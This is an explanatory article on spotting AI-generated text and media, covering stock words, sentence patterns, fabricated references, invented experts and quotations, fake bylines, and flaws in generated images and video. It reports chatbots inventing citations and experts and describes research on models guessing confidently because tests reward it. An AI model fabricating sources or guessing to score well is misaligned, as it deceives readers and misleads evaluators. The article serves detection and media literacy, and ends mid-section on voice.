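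The same method gives a minimum for AI use. The share of 2024 abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, so language models had probably been used on at least 5.2 percent of abstracts. The researchers got 13.4 percent when they combined ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "within", and 13.6 percent with a separate set of 291 rarer words. The real share is probably higher, because an AI-edited abstract may contain none of these words. Some scientists may instead have picked up the words from chatbots and used them unaided, though the researchers expect this effect to be much smaller.

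Nobody knows for certain why "delve" became so common. A McGill University article mentions a theory, held by the journalist Alex Hern among others, that companies employed people in Africa to rate or moderate chatbot output, and that "delve" is more frequent in African English.

The Wikipedia volunteers say that one or two stock words may be a coincidence, but that a large number of them is among the strongest signs. They stress that the list covers only those exact words, not their synonyms. Chatbots also tend to replace plain verbs when they revise a text. For example, a 2023 edit to a sentence about an art association's gallery replaced "is" with "serves as", which is longer and adds no meaning.

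### Sentence patterns

Many inflated claims come at the end of a sentence, in a phrase that starts with an "-ing" verb. An edit about an Indian railway station listed its upgrades and added "reflecting its continued relevance in the regional and national transportation landscape". This construction allows a writer to attach an opinion to a fact without saying whose opinion it is.

Reinhart and colleagues measured such habits by having six models continue 500-word passages of human writing for another 500 words. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that the models trained to follow instructions used these "-ing" clauses two to five times as often as people did. They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "implementation". Using 66 features like these, a program picked the correct source of a text from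 seven options (the six models or a person) 66 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for guessing.

Another pattern is the contrast "not just X, it's Y". One edit describes a self-portrait by the artist Yayoi Kusama as "not only a work of self-representation, but a visual document of her obsessions". Such a contrast is useful when it corrects something readers believe, but nobody had claimed that the picture was only a self-portrait. The pattern makes a plain description sound like an insight, which may be why raters score it highly. In recent text, the volunteers more often see it reversed, as "Y rather than X".

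Groups of three make thin material seem complete. A 2026 edit about the film *Ne Zha* credits it with "contemporary values, modern aesthetics, and digital animation technology". People have long used threes in speeches and advertising, so models had many examples to learn from. The volunteers consider the pattern a stronger sign of AI writing where few people would bother with rhetoric, such as in the short notes editors write to explain their changes.

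A chatbot can introduce these features into a person's own work. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that, compared with essays people wrote themselves, essays written using a model had about half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives. Even when models made only minimal edits, they raised the number of adjectives by 40 to 87 percent and cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. A student who asks for light corrections may therefore get back an essay that shows these signs, even though the argument is still the student's.

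### The shape of the whole text

Chatbot answers often contain lists in which every item has a bold label, a colon and a short explanation. One item in a list from a 2024 edit about rotary saws reads "Heavy-Duty Rotary Saws: Designed for tougher materials such as tiles, metals, and plastics". Reward models give this layout higher scores, and the training data includes many examples from slide decks, sales pitches and software instructions. Lists work well for instructions, but in an argument they let a writer leave out how one point leads to the next.

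Paragraphs can be just as uniform. In a 2023 rewrite of the article on international economic law, three consecutive sections open by saying that digital technology "has revolutionized" the field, that sustainable development "is increasingly important", and that human rights are "a growing area of focus". A sentence about a topic's importance can open a section on anything, so it is always a probable choice.

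Uniform sentence length is a weaker sign of AI text than its reputation suggests. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* reports that six older models varied their sentence length less than journalists did. But *The folk signals, measured* (2026), by Opace, an agency with its own AI content tools, found the measure almost useless on 5,935 pairs of texts matched for style and length. It scored 0.521 on a scale that gives the chance of ranking a random AI text above a random human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two results are compatible, because averages over thousands of articles can differ even when sentence length reveals very little about a single article. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) combines many features of scientific text, including the models' extra negations and missing dates, and reaches only 0.65 on the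 same scale.

Older chatbots often ended a paragraph or section by repeating its main idea after "In summary" or "Overall", a habit the Wikipedia volunteers now list as a historical sign. Tidy endings, which typically mention a difficulty and then turn optimistic, have lasted longer. In a 2024 edit, Korattur, a district of Chennai, "faces challenges typical of urban areas" and a little later "continues to thrive". A July 2026 draft on Spanish fashion follows the same formula. Such an ending makes an answer look finished and offends nobody, so raters have little reason to mark it down.

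In the volunteers' experience, several popular signs don't work. They include perfect grammar, formal or bland prose, a mixture of casual and formal language, and missing citations. More than 570,000 Wikipedia articles carry a tag for missing citations, and most of those articles are older than chatbots.

### One paragraph taken apart

The following paragraph about a fictional library imitates the chatbot style of about 2024. The phrases in bold contain no checkable facts.

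> Founded in 1987, the Harlow Street Library **stands as a vibrant testament to the town's enduring commitment to learning. It is not just a library; it is a gathering place for readers, families, and dreamers alike.** The building houses 40,000 books and opens six days a week, **underscoring its pivotal role in the local community. Experts have noted its lasting impact on literacy, creativity, and connection.** In 2019, the library added a reading room for children, **marking a significant step in its ongoing journey.** Despite challenges such as limited funding, the Harlow Street Library **continues to thrive, fostering a brighter future for generations to come.**

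| Wording | Sign |
|---|---|
| "stands as a vibrant testament" | Inflated importance, stock words, no plain "is" |
| "not just a library; it is" | Contrast with something nobody claimed |
| "readers, families, and dreamers"; "literacy, creativity, and connection" | Groups of three |
| "underscoring its pivotal role"; "marking a significant step" | Opinion attached with an "-ing" verb |
| "Experts have noted" | Vague attribution |
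| "Despite challenges ... continues to thrive" | Tidy ending |

Without the bold phrases, and with the grammar repaired, 105 words shrink to 29:

> The Harlow Street Library dates from 1987. It has 40,000 books and opens six days a week. In 2019 it added a children's reading room. Its funding is limited.

The short version is easier to read but no more reliable. Nobody has checked the number of books, and without a figure, "limited" could describe almost any library's budget. The long version doesn't prove AI use, since a press officer could have written it before AI writing tools existed.

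### Which signs have faded

The Wikipedia volunteers sort stock words by period. They place "delve", "tapestry" and "testament" in 2023 and early 2024, when GPT-4 was current. For the GPT-5 period, from mid-2025 to mid-2026, the general list has only "emphasizing", "enhance", "highlighting" and "showcasing". Since then, with GPT-6, they have noticed plainer words such as "quietly", "steady", "practical" and "dependable", in short sentences of 8 to 20 words. They also see more disclaimers about which sources are available and how to use them.

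Wikipedia's volunteers no longer list the em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence, as a current sign of AI writing. It was still a current sign when FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quoted their guide in October 2025. A year later, they classify it as historical and date its overuse from 2022 to September 2026. The Economist had already found this change under way in July 2026. According to thenote.app's summary of *How to Spot AI Writing*, the magazine had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write articles from summaries of its own, then compared the results with its journalism, other newspapers' journalism and extracts from novels. In the passage that Gruber (2026) quotes, the magazine reports that only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers and that ChatGPT used fewer than anyone else.

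The evidence on commas and sentence length conflicts. The Economist found that chatbots wrote longer sentences than people, with fewer commas. The volunteers report shorter sentences and more commas from the newest models, but they cite only one product review for the GPT-6 pattern, and one of their statements about commas is tagged "citation needed". The two accounts may describe different models. The latest entries in the guide will remain its least certain until somebody measures the newest models on a large sample.

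Bestvater and colleagues counted four signs on webpages published after ChatGPT's release, including pages written by people and pages written by models. The figures are six-month averages per 10,000 words. An Oxford comma is the comma before "and" in a list.

| | Em dashes | Oxford commas | Stock words | "Not just X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 5.8 | 34.0 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| Early 2024 | 5.3 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
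| Late 2024 | 4.6 | 44.1 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| Early 2025 | 6.3 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| Late 2025 | 8.6 | 51.1 | 28.2 | 2.7 |
| Early 2026 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 26.0 | 2.4 |

The use of stock words more than doubled within a year of early 2023 and has changed little since. Both stock words and "not just X" became less common in early 2026, but this may not be a lasting decline, since stock words also dipped in late 2024 and then recovered. The list of 27 stock words and phrases includes ordinary ones such as "key" and "significant", which limits how far the count could fall.

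Em dashes kept getting more common on the web even as some new models stopped using them. Each snapshot includes pages from earlier years, so older models' output stays in the count, and many people still use those models. The rise is even steeper in newsletters. Brewster (2026), in *AI-Generated Substacks?*, examined 1,276 essays from top Substack publications and found nearly five em dashes per 1,000 words in 2026, compared with about one before ChatGPT. The 2026 newsletter rate is more than four times the rate on the web early that year. The count alone can't show how much of the increase comes from AI and how much from a fashion among writers.

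Any fixed list of signs goes out of date, partly because the people who build and use chatbots can read it. Companies try to remove a habit once it becomes notorious, as OpenAI did with the em dash in GPT-5.1. Models may also have learned from the lists, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *10 Signs of AI Writing That 99% of People Miss* suggests, and a user can paste a list into a prompt and ask the chatbot to avoid everything on it. People also adopt words they read in chatbot text, which makes those words weaker evidence. Editors build their lists from the texts they catch, so they rarely learn new signs from texts that show none of the known ones.

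No list of signs fits every model or kind of writing, even when new. ChatGPT tends to write "blood glucose levels" where Gemini writes "high blood sugar", according to Scientific American. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles* describes differences between models that remained after the text was rephrased, translated or summarised. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models clustered by model even though each model was imitating individual people. Signs also vary by genre. The Wikipedia volunteers list phrases such as "one of the best" as more typical of human editors, but *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts "one of the most" 2,787 times in a collection of model output and 870 times in a human one.

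### Combining weak signs

Odds show how much a sign should raise the suspicion that a text is AI-generated. If 10 percent of the texts in a collection are AI-generated, the odds that a random one is AI-generated are 1 to 9. If a sign is three times as likely to appear in an AI text as in a human one, finding it triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the odds to 9 to 9, or 50 percent.

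The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 hypothetical texts, where each sign appears in 60 percent of the AI texts and 20 percent of the human ones.

| | AI-generated | Human-written | Share AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| First sign present | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Both present, signs independent | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Both present, signs linked | 48 | 108 | 31% |

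Two signs are independent here if, among the human texts, those with the first sign are no more likely than the rest to have the second, and the same is true among the AI texts. Real signs are rarely independent. A press officer who writes "vibrant" is also likely to group things in threes and end on a hopeful note, because all of these are common in promotional writing. The last row assumes that the second sign appears in 60 percent of the human texts with the first sign and 80 percent of the AI texts with the first sign. The second sign then raises the probability only from 25 to 31 percent. Someone who finds five features in the library paragraph has mostly found repeated evidence of a single promotional style.

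A missing sign lowers the probability that a text is AI-generated. A text without the first sign belongs to a group of 40 AI texts and 720 human ones, so the probability falls from 10 to about 5 percent. A reader who counts only the signs that are present will therefore suspect too many people. The probability also depends on the base rate. If only 1 percent of the texts are AI-generated, a sign with a ratio of three raises the probability to only about 3 percent.

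The ratio is hard to know. An independent researcher cited in the McGill article found that GPT-4.1 used em dashes 3.28 times as often as people did in standard essays. But finding one dash doesn't multiply the odds that AI wrote an essay by 3.28. If nearly every long essay contains at least one, a single dash is almost worthless as evidence, and only an unusual number helps. Rare words can be much stronger evidence. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected in 2024, so the earlier trend accounts for only about one in 28 of the abstracts containing it. But that ratio applies to biomedical abstracts from one year, and chatbots have since largely stopped using the word.

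The ratio also depends on the writer. In *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint*, Miranda (2026) objects to readers who find his em dashes suspicious, since he learned to use them from a writing manual long before ChatGPT. For someone like him, the ratio is close to one. A writer's own older work is therefore a better comparison than the average writer's work. If someone's style has stayed the same since before ChatGPT's release, the Wikipedia volunteers treat that as evidence against AI use, even if the style is full of bold type and lists.

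## Signs in facts, sources and bylines

Faults in a text's facts, sources or byline are better evidence that nobody checked it than its style is. Whoever wrote the draft, a careful editor might leave in the word "crucial" or a list of three, but would remove a chatbot's message to its user or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

In August 2025, Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a quick-deletion rule based on this difference. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* presents the rule as an example for other sites. In the November 2025 version of Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, the rule applied to "LLM-generated pages without human review" (LLM stands for large language model). Its three criteria were text that a chatbot had addressed to its user and two kinds of faulty citation.

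### Chatbot text left in the article

A chatbot's reply left in an article is the strongest of these signs, since a person writing the article has no reason to type one. In May 2026 The Telegraph published a story about Donald Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping that included a chatbot's offer of two more subheadings to "maintain that authoritative, broadsheet pace". According to Tobitt, the paper soon deleted the paragraph and declined to comment. Two months later, a Marie Claire Australia article about a film of *The Odyssey* included an explanation of why one phrase "lands more naturally" than another. The publisher, Are Media, said the reporter had used AI to refine the wording, as its policy allows.

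Leftovers like these don't show who wrote the rest of the text. Both articles may be human work that a chatbot edited.

Placeholders are blanks that a chatbot leaves for its user to fill in. The Wikipedia volunteers have collected a complaint about the article on "[Entertainer's Name]", a citation dated "2025-XX-XX", and another with the web address "INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30". Even specialists miss them, and *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of false references in papers from computational linguistics conferences, lists one titled "Your paper title here". A placeholder is slightly weaker evidence than a reply, because people also work from templates and forget to complete them.

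ChatGPT sometimes adds a tag containing its name to the end of a link. Wikipedia volunteers treat the tag as near-proof that someone used ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT wrote the text, since some editors use it only to find sources. The tag is also poor evidence of carelessness, because the person who pasted the link may have read the page.

### References that don't exist or don't fit

A fabricated reference is nearly as strong a sign, because anyone who tried to open it would have noticed. In one example from the Wikipedia volunteers, ChatGPT supported a passage on Ohm's law with two nonexistent articles from an engineering journal. Both had a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to an article, but the DOIs belong to other papers. The second article was dated 1967, more than 30 years after its supposed author died.

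An ISBN can also reveal a fabricated reference. Its last digit is calculated from the others, so an invented number will usually fail the check. A Wikipedia draft from May 2025 contained the ISBN 979-8-987654321-0, which has one digit too many and whose last ten digits run from nine down to zero.

A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch. One passage in the volunteers' collection says traditionalists appeal to the ideas of Edmund Burke, and cites page 12 of Barry Goldwater's *The Conscience of a Conservative*. The book exists and is on the right subject, but a search of an online copy for "Burke" finds nothing. Software that only tests whether a source exists would pass this reference.

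Dead links need more care, because real pages also disappear. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old webpages, to distinguish invented links from links to pages that had disappeared. They took links from ten AI systems, most of them chatbots with web search, and counted a link as invented if it failed to load and the archive had no copy. Between 3 and 13 percent of links met both conditions, depending on the system. Up to 7 percent were dead but archived, so those pages had once existed. The archive is incomplete, so a missing copy doesn't prove that a page never existed.

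The researchers then gave three newer models a tool for testing links and let them replace the bad ones. The share of broken links fell below 1 percent for all three. Since links are so easy to check, if an article has several dead, unarchived ones, probably neither a person nor software checked them.

Fabricated references have also reached the scientific literature. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit in which Maxim Topaz and colleagues examined nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers citing a work that didn't exist rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

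The total number of fabricated references is uncertain. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 over the whole period. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates 146,932 for 2025 alone, from 111 million references. The librarian Aaron Tay, who compares the two audits, notes that the larger one also covers other fields and that the smaller one tried to verify references that had PubMed identifiers. Invented references often lack a valid identifier, which may explain much of the gap.

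### How a model makes up a reference

Suppose a user asks a chatbot without web search for a study on whether school libraries improve reading. The model generates a citation without looking anything up. It starts with a surname that often appears in education research, then adds a likely co-author, a recent year, a title made from the field's usual words, and a journal that publishes such work. The same process correctly reproduces a famous study that appeared hundreds of times in the training text, but for a study that appeared only once, the model has little more than the general pattern to work from.

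Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this mathematically. They imagine a test in which a model has to sort statements into true and false, with equal numbers of each. Under certain conditions, the error rates are related roughly as follows:

share of false statements when writing ≥ 2 × share of mistakes when sorting

A model that knows nothing about a subject gets about half the test wrong, so nearly everything it writes on that subject will be false. The estimate is simpler for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. References are partly similar, because nobody can work out who wrote a paper from its topic.

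Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of answering "I don't know" because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. The researchers want the main tests to stop penalising "I don't know", because adding a few hallucination tests wouldn't change the incentive to guess.

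In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured which parts of a reference go wrong. They had nine fairly small open models produce 108,000 computer science references from memory. The model with the most complete references, asked for five at a time, got the title right in 46 percent of them, the authors in only 16 percent, and the whole reference in 10.5 percent. If errors in the five parts were independent, that last figure would be below 1 percent, so the model must have memorised some papers well and made up details for the others. Large commercial models with web search do much better, but a real title still doesn't mean that the names beside it are right.

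Many false references are distorted versions of real ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared unverifiable citations with a database of real titles and found distortion more common than pure invention. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes titles that nearly paraphrase real ones, and author lists that recombine surnames from the field. Nature (2026) reports that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a citation of his work with a title much like that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The citation gave the journal as Nature, where he had never published the paper, and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint.

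Asking an AI system for more references may increase the number of invalid ones. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents and found more invalid references when the instructions on citing were stricter. With looser instructions, the systems more often made claims without support. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because a model that must supply a reference has to write something even when it has no valid one.

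### Invented people and invented quotations

A model can invent an expert the same way it invents a reference, by combining a plausible name with a real organisation and a suitable opinion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, found five invented EFF experts in articles on a site called News-USA Today in the spring of 2026. The site had quoted Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen within two months. EFF recognised the fabrication easily because it knows who works there, but a reader would have had to look up the names on its website.

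News-USA Today claims to rely on "verifiable sources and public documents". It didn't answer EFF's messages, and on June 9 it published another story, this time quoting an invented EFF executive director. EFF doesn't know for certain that AI wrote the articles, but nobody at the site checked the names with EFF, whether AI or a person made them up.

Quotations from real people often go wrong when a writer asks a chatbot to summarise a document. The summary comes back in quotation marks, or the writer later mistakes it for a transcript. This happened to Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the newspaper publisher Mediahuis Ireland, in his newsletter about journalism. Menno van den Bos, a reporter at the Dutch paper NRC, checked the quotations against their supposed sources and couldn't verify those in 15 of 53 posts. One of the people misquoted wrote in Columbia Journalism Review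 that the newsletter had attributed quotations from a special issue to eight people who didn't appear in it. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch from his fellowship in March 2026. He admitted trusting the summaries, and said he had known about two of the faulty articles since late 2025 but hadn't corrected them.

The New York Times made a similar mistake in April 2026, when it quoted the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre calling politicians who switch parties "turncoats". The words came from an AI summary of his views. The paper replaced them more than two weeks later with a passage from a real speech, and said in a note that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. An article otherwise written by a professional reporter can therefore contain an invented quotation.

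### Authors without a history

An unfamiliar byline is weaker evidence, because every writer has a first article and some have good reasons to use a pseudonym. It is more suspicious when there is no record of the author's claimed career. The Mississippi Free Press published a column by an invented author in April 2026 and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match the byline. The editor then found that the social media links in the writer's emails were dead or had never existed, and that the portrait was AI-generated. The paper replaced the column with a note.

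A few published articles can make an invented author look real. Canadian outlets ran work under the name Daniel Robson more than two dozen times before Türkiye Today received an odd pitch from him and asked for a video call, which he refused. The editor of Policy Options had accepted one of his articles partly because other Canadian publications had already run his work, an effect the editor calls "a form of trust cascade". Several of the outlets removed his work, and the Ottawa Citizen now requires new opinion writers to meet a staff journalist in person.

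Impostors can also use the name and track record of a real journalist. In mid-2026, Science published an article on how the heartbeat affects the brain, under the byline of Caroline Williams, an established freelance journalist. Three months later, its editors saw posts in which the real Williams warned that someone was impersonating her. They removed the article on September 16 and tried to recover the £1,000 fee. They had found no specific errors in it, but two of the quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories.

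Editing removes these signs only if it includes checking the facts, sources and byline. According to the real Williams, who saw the original draft, Science's editors had put it through several rounds of revision. They worked hard on the prose, but both they and the people quoted had dealt with the author only by email.

### Detail that would fit any story

A reporter who has visited a restaurant can usually describe details specific to that visit, while a model can draw only on what restaurants tend to have in common. In June 2025 the Toronto magazine The Grind delayed its food issue after finding that one writer, who had described two local restaurants and quoted people there, was not in Canada. The writer admitted that the people and places were "fictional composites". The editors then rechecked the other commissions and strongly suspected AI in seven of them, which they found "too neat,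 too vague". When they asked for sources, some of the writers supplied false phone numbers.

The vagueness was a reason to ask questions, but the phone numbers were much better evidence. Hurried human writers are vague too, and a reporter may leave out details to protect someone. Chatbots can also invent very specific details. The freelance persona Margaux Blanchard, whose articles Wired and Business Insider withdrew in 2025, pitched the magazine Dispatch a story about Gravemont, supposedly a disused mining town in Colorado. According to The Mill, the editor searched for more about Gravemont and found that no such town existed.

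### A five-minute check

A reader can test an article for the main faults in four steps:

1. Follow one citation (90 seconds). Choose the one behind the most important claim, open it, and search the page for the relevant name or number. If the link is dead, try the Wayback Machine. For a paper, check that the DOI leads to the same title and authors.
2. Search for one quotation (90 seconds). Put about eight of its words in quotation marks and add the speaker's name. If nothing comes up, the writer may have done an original interview, so see whether the speaker's employer lists that person.
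3. Look up the author (one minute). Useful evidence includes older work on other sites and a profile that the author didn't write.
4. Count the articles (one minute). Open the author's page or the site's latest news and count one day's output per person. Quartz's 52 under one byline is far too many for original reporting, though an automated weather page may reasonably publish more.

The first step requires finding the document itself, not just a search result for it. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) explains that Google Scholar creates entries marked "[CITATION]" for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. A fabricated reference can therefore get an entry once a published paper includes it.

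In June 2025, the technology news site WinBuzzer ran a story about a lawsuit against Microsoft over pirated books. It quoted Corynne McSherry of EFF and linked to the article the quotation supposedly came from. The quotation fails the first step of the routine, because the link is fake and McSherry never wrote such an article. By September, a search for the quotation could have led to two later WinBuzzer stories that repeat it. It fails the second step too, because those stories are by the same journalist and so confirm nothing.

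The author passes the third step, because Markus Kasanmascheff is a real person, the site's founder and editor-in-chief, and he answered when EFF wrote to him. EFF doesn't say how many articles the site published per day, so a reader would have to count them for the fourth step. A reader could fairly conclude that nobody had verified this quotation, but not that AI had written the story. Kasanmascheff's reply supports that conclusion. He apologised for what he called "AI slop" and said that he edited every article by hand but had relied too much on AI tools for research and citations.

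Passing the routine is weaker evidence than failing it, because the routine checks only a small part of an article. If 3 of an article's 20 references are fabricated, checking one at random has a 15 percent chance of finding a fabricated one, and checking five has a chance of about 60 percent. The routine also can't verify what was said in a private interview, so an invented remark attributed to a real expert may go undetected unless someone asks the expert.

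A failed check does not show that AI wrote the text, either. In a report on a Wyoming journalist whose stories contained AI-generated quotations, Fortune (2024) points out that journalists were ruining their careers by making up quotes long before chatbots. Plagiarists copy real quotations, which pass a quick search unless the reader notices the earlier date. The audit of American newspapers also found factual errors in a few of the human-written articles.

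An AI-assisted article with sound sources and a real author will pass every step, as it should if the aim is to find unchecked work. But a publisher can now use software to test an article's links before publication, so the article could pass the first step without anyone having read it.

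## Signs in images, video, voice and slides

A picture or recording usually has no citations to check, so people who suspect AI look for faults in the picture or recording itself. These faults come from how each kind of generator works. Like the signs in wording, many of the well-known ones have become less common since 2023.

### Images

Many image generators compress a picture before they work on it, because removing noise from a smaller version takes much less computing. Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022, turned a picture of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 colour values) into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, or 16,384 numbers in total, 48 times fewer. Each cell stands for a square of 8 by 8 pixels. A face that fills the picture covers more than a thousand cells, but a letter on a distant shop sign may cover only two. The letter's shape must then fit in eight numbers,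 which makes errors more likely.

**Garbled lettering** had another cause. The part of the model that processed the prompt split text into words or chunks of words, so it held little information about spelling. The model learned what lettering looks like but not which letters make up a word. By 2025 the leading models could spell headlines and short labels correctly. Mistakes remain more likely on book spines, maps and background signs, where the prompt seldom specifies the words.

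**Impossible objects** appear because a model learns which shapes and colours tend to occur together, usually without building a three-dimensional scene. Parts that look right on their own can therefore fail to fit together. A chair leg disappears behind a table and never comes out, or the arm of a pair of glasses turns into hair. Hands were especially hard for models to draw because fingers overlap and photographs often hide some of them.

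Counting fingers was good advice in 2022 and 2023, but newer models usually draw five, so a normal hand is now almost no evidence that a picture is real. A sixth finger is still strong evidence of AI and of a careless publisher. In May 2026, official election ads in the Baltimore area showed extra fingers and a wrong Maryland flag, according to Hoodline (2026), which cites the television station WBAL. A resident told the station that the ads looked "not revised", and county staff removed them after people pointed out the errors. Checking flags will probably remain useful for longer than counting fingers, because a model that draws hands perfectly can still get a particular flag, uniform or building wrong, and anyone can compare it with the real one.

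**Wrong light or perspective** is harder to see but easier to test. In a photograph, lines that are parallel in reality, such as the edges of a straight road, meet at a single point when extended. Shadows can be tested by drawing a line from the tip of each shadow through the tip of the object that casts it. If there is one light source, all these lines should meet at one point or run parallel, even on uneven ground. Several lamps or a wide-angle lens can make a real photograph fail these tests. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but publishers often miss those that remain, because few people notice a slightly wrong shadow.

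**Uniform gloss** comes partly from a technique called guidance. At each step, the generator estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

final estimate = estimate without prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

If *w* is 1, the result is the estimate with the prompt. Early models often used values around 7. For "a fisherman", a value that high pushes the picture towards whatever most distinguishes pictures of fishermen, perhaps a beard and a woollen cap, and tends to strengthen colours and contrast. Many developers also train their models on pictures that people rated as attractive. The usual result is smooth skin, warm light and a blurred background. In 2026 this glossy look remains mainly as a default style, which a user can avoid by asking for a bad phone snapshot. It is a weak sign anyway, because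 advertising photographers have long aimed for the same look.

### The Baltimore Sun's cartoons

On September 4, 2026, The Baltimore Sun ran an editorial cartoon about crime in the city's Fells Point neighbourhood, with a note that the paper's editorial staff had produced it "using artificial intelligence tools", as The Daily Cartoonist's *Baltimore Sun Going With A.I. Cartoons* (2026) reported the same day. A year earlier the paper had fired Kevin Kallaugher, its cartoonist of 31 years. The Daily Cartoonist's follow-up, *More About Baltimore Sun’s A.I. (Anti-Integrity) Cartoons* (2026), tentatively traced the practice back to August 14 and listed at least seven such cartoons in four weeks.

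The note confirms that the cartoons are AI-generated, so they show what a newspaper was willing to publish from a 2026 image generator. Shen and Reutter (2026) complained in *A.I. “slops” over into political cartooning at The Baltimore Sun* that the residents and the mayor, Brandon Scott, all looked "generic". In *Saying No to AI Slop — and The Baltimore Sun*, Varela (2026) found bizarre speech balloons, staring faces and "random checklist items" in another cartoon, which shows the mayor at a meeting. Guidance tends to produce generic faces. The checklist may be background text that the prompt left open. Tests of light and perspective are little use here, because cartoonists distort both on purpose.

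In *Open Letter on AI use in editorial cartooning*, written for the Herb Block Foundation, which awards a prize for such cartoons, Rogers calls the Fells Point picture "nothing more than an ad" for local businesses. That objection would apply even if the drawing were flawless. A cartoonist normally starts with an opinion and looks for a picture to express it. If a prompt contains only a subject, the generator will draw what usually goes with that subject, such as a street, some shops and a mayor. But an editor could put a sharp idea into the prompt, and people have drawn plenty of pointless cartoons by hand, so the lack of a point is a flaw that doesn't show whether a person or AI drew the picture.

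The critics are also not neutral. Many are cartoonists, who could lose work to AI, and Varela writes for the campaign group Free Press. In its open letter, the Association of American Editorial Cartoonists condemns AI for "theft from artists" as well as for dull results, so its members would presumably have objected to a good AI cartoon too.

The paper has said little in its defence. Its publisher and editor-in-chief, Trif Alatzas, did not respond to Shen and Reutter's questions. As Popverse's *The Baltimore Sun’s AI cartoons have drawn a blistering response* points out, the credit names neither the tool nor the staff involved. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much work went into the cartoons.

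Alatzas had defended AI in February, after the paper published two AI-generated political analyses with a note that staff had reviewed them. "To ignore this powerful tool would be a mistake," he told Shen (2026) in *Union denounces AI-generated news stories*. One of the analyses twice called Donald Trump the "former President" while he was in office. Alatzas admitted that the paper should have caught the error. The note on the September cartoon doesn't mention a review.

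### Video

A video generator removes noise from many frames together. In a common design, it divides the clip into small blocks, each covering part of the picture for a few frames, and compares every block with every other. This helps keep details consistent between frames, such as the colour of a coat. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of blocks, so doubling the clip's length quadruples the comparisons.

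That cost is one reason early tools made **very short shots**. Google's Veo 3, released in 2025, produced eight-second clips, and anyone who wanted a longer film had to join several together. A video made entirely of shots under ten seconds therefore became suspicious. This was always a weak sign, because people who edit advertisements and social media videos also cut quickly, and it is getting weaker because newer tools can continue a clip from its last frames.

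**Objects that change between frames** are a more durable sign. The best things to watch are those that leave the picture and come back, because the generator keeps no list of what is in the scene. If a woman in a patterned shirt walks behind a van, the model has to reconstruct the pattern from earlier frames when she reappears, and it may get it wrong. The risk is greater between separately generated clips, where a ring can move to the other hand or a window to another wall.

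**Broken physics** has a similar origin. A model learns how movement usually looks without calculating weight or force. Walking and pouring water are common in training videos, and newer models handle them well. Mistakes are more likely when several things touch in an unusual way. A glass may shatter before it reaches the floor, or two wrestlers may briefly share an arm.

A video of one person talking to the camera avoids nearly all these difficulties. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an AI-generated video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a US Senate seat in Texas. He appears to stand in front of an American flag and read out his own five-year-old tweets. Capital News Service (2026) says the audio "sounds like his voice". Hardly anything moves out of view and no objects collide, so someone who searched the video for visual faults could easily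 find none.

Strange physics can also be deliberate. The journalism institute Poynter describes AI-generated clips from Cleveland.com in which a local skyscraper has googly eyes and talks about a baseball player's marriage proposal. Viewers would not mistake this for real footage, and it is not evidence that the editors failed to check the clips.

### Voice

A voice generator converts text into short units of sound that imitate a sample of a voice, then turns those units into a recording. Some tools need a sample of only a few seconds.

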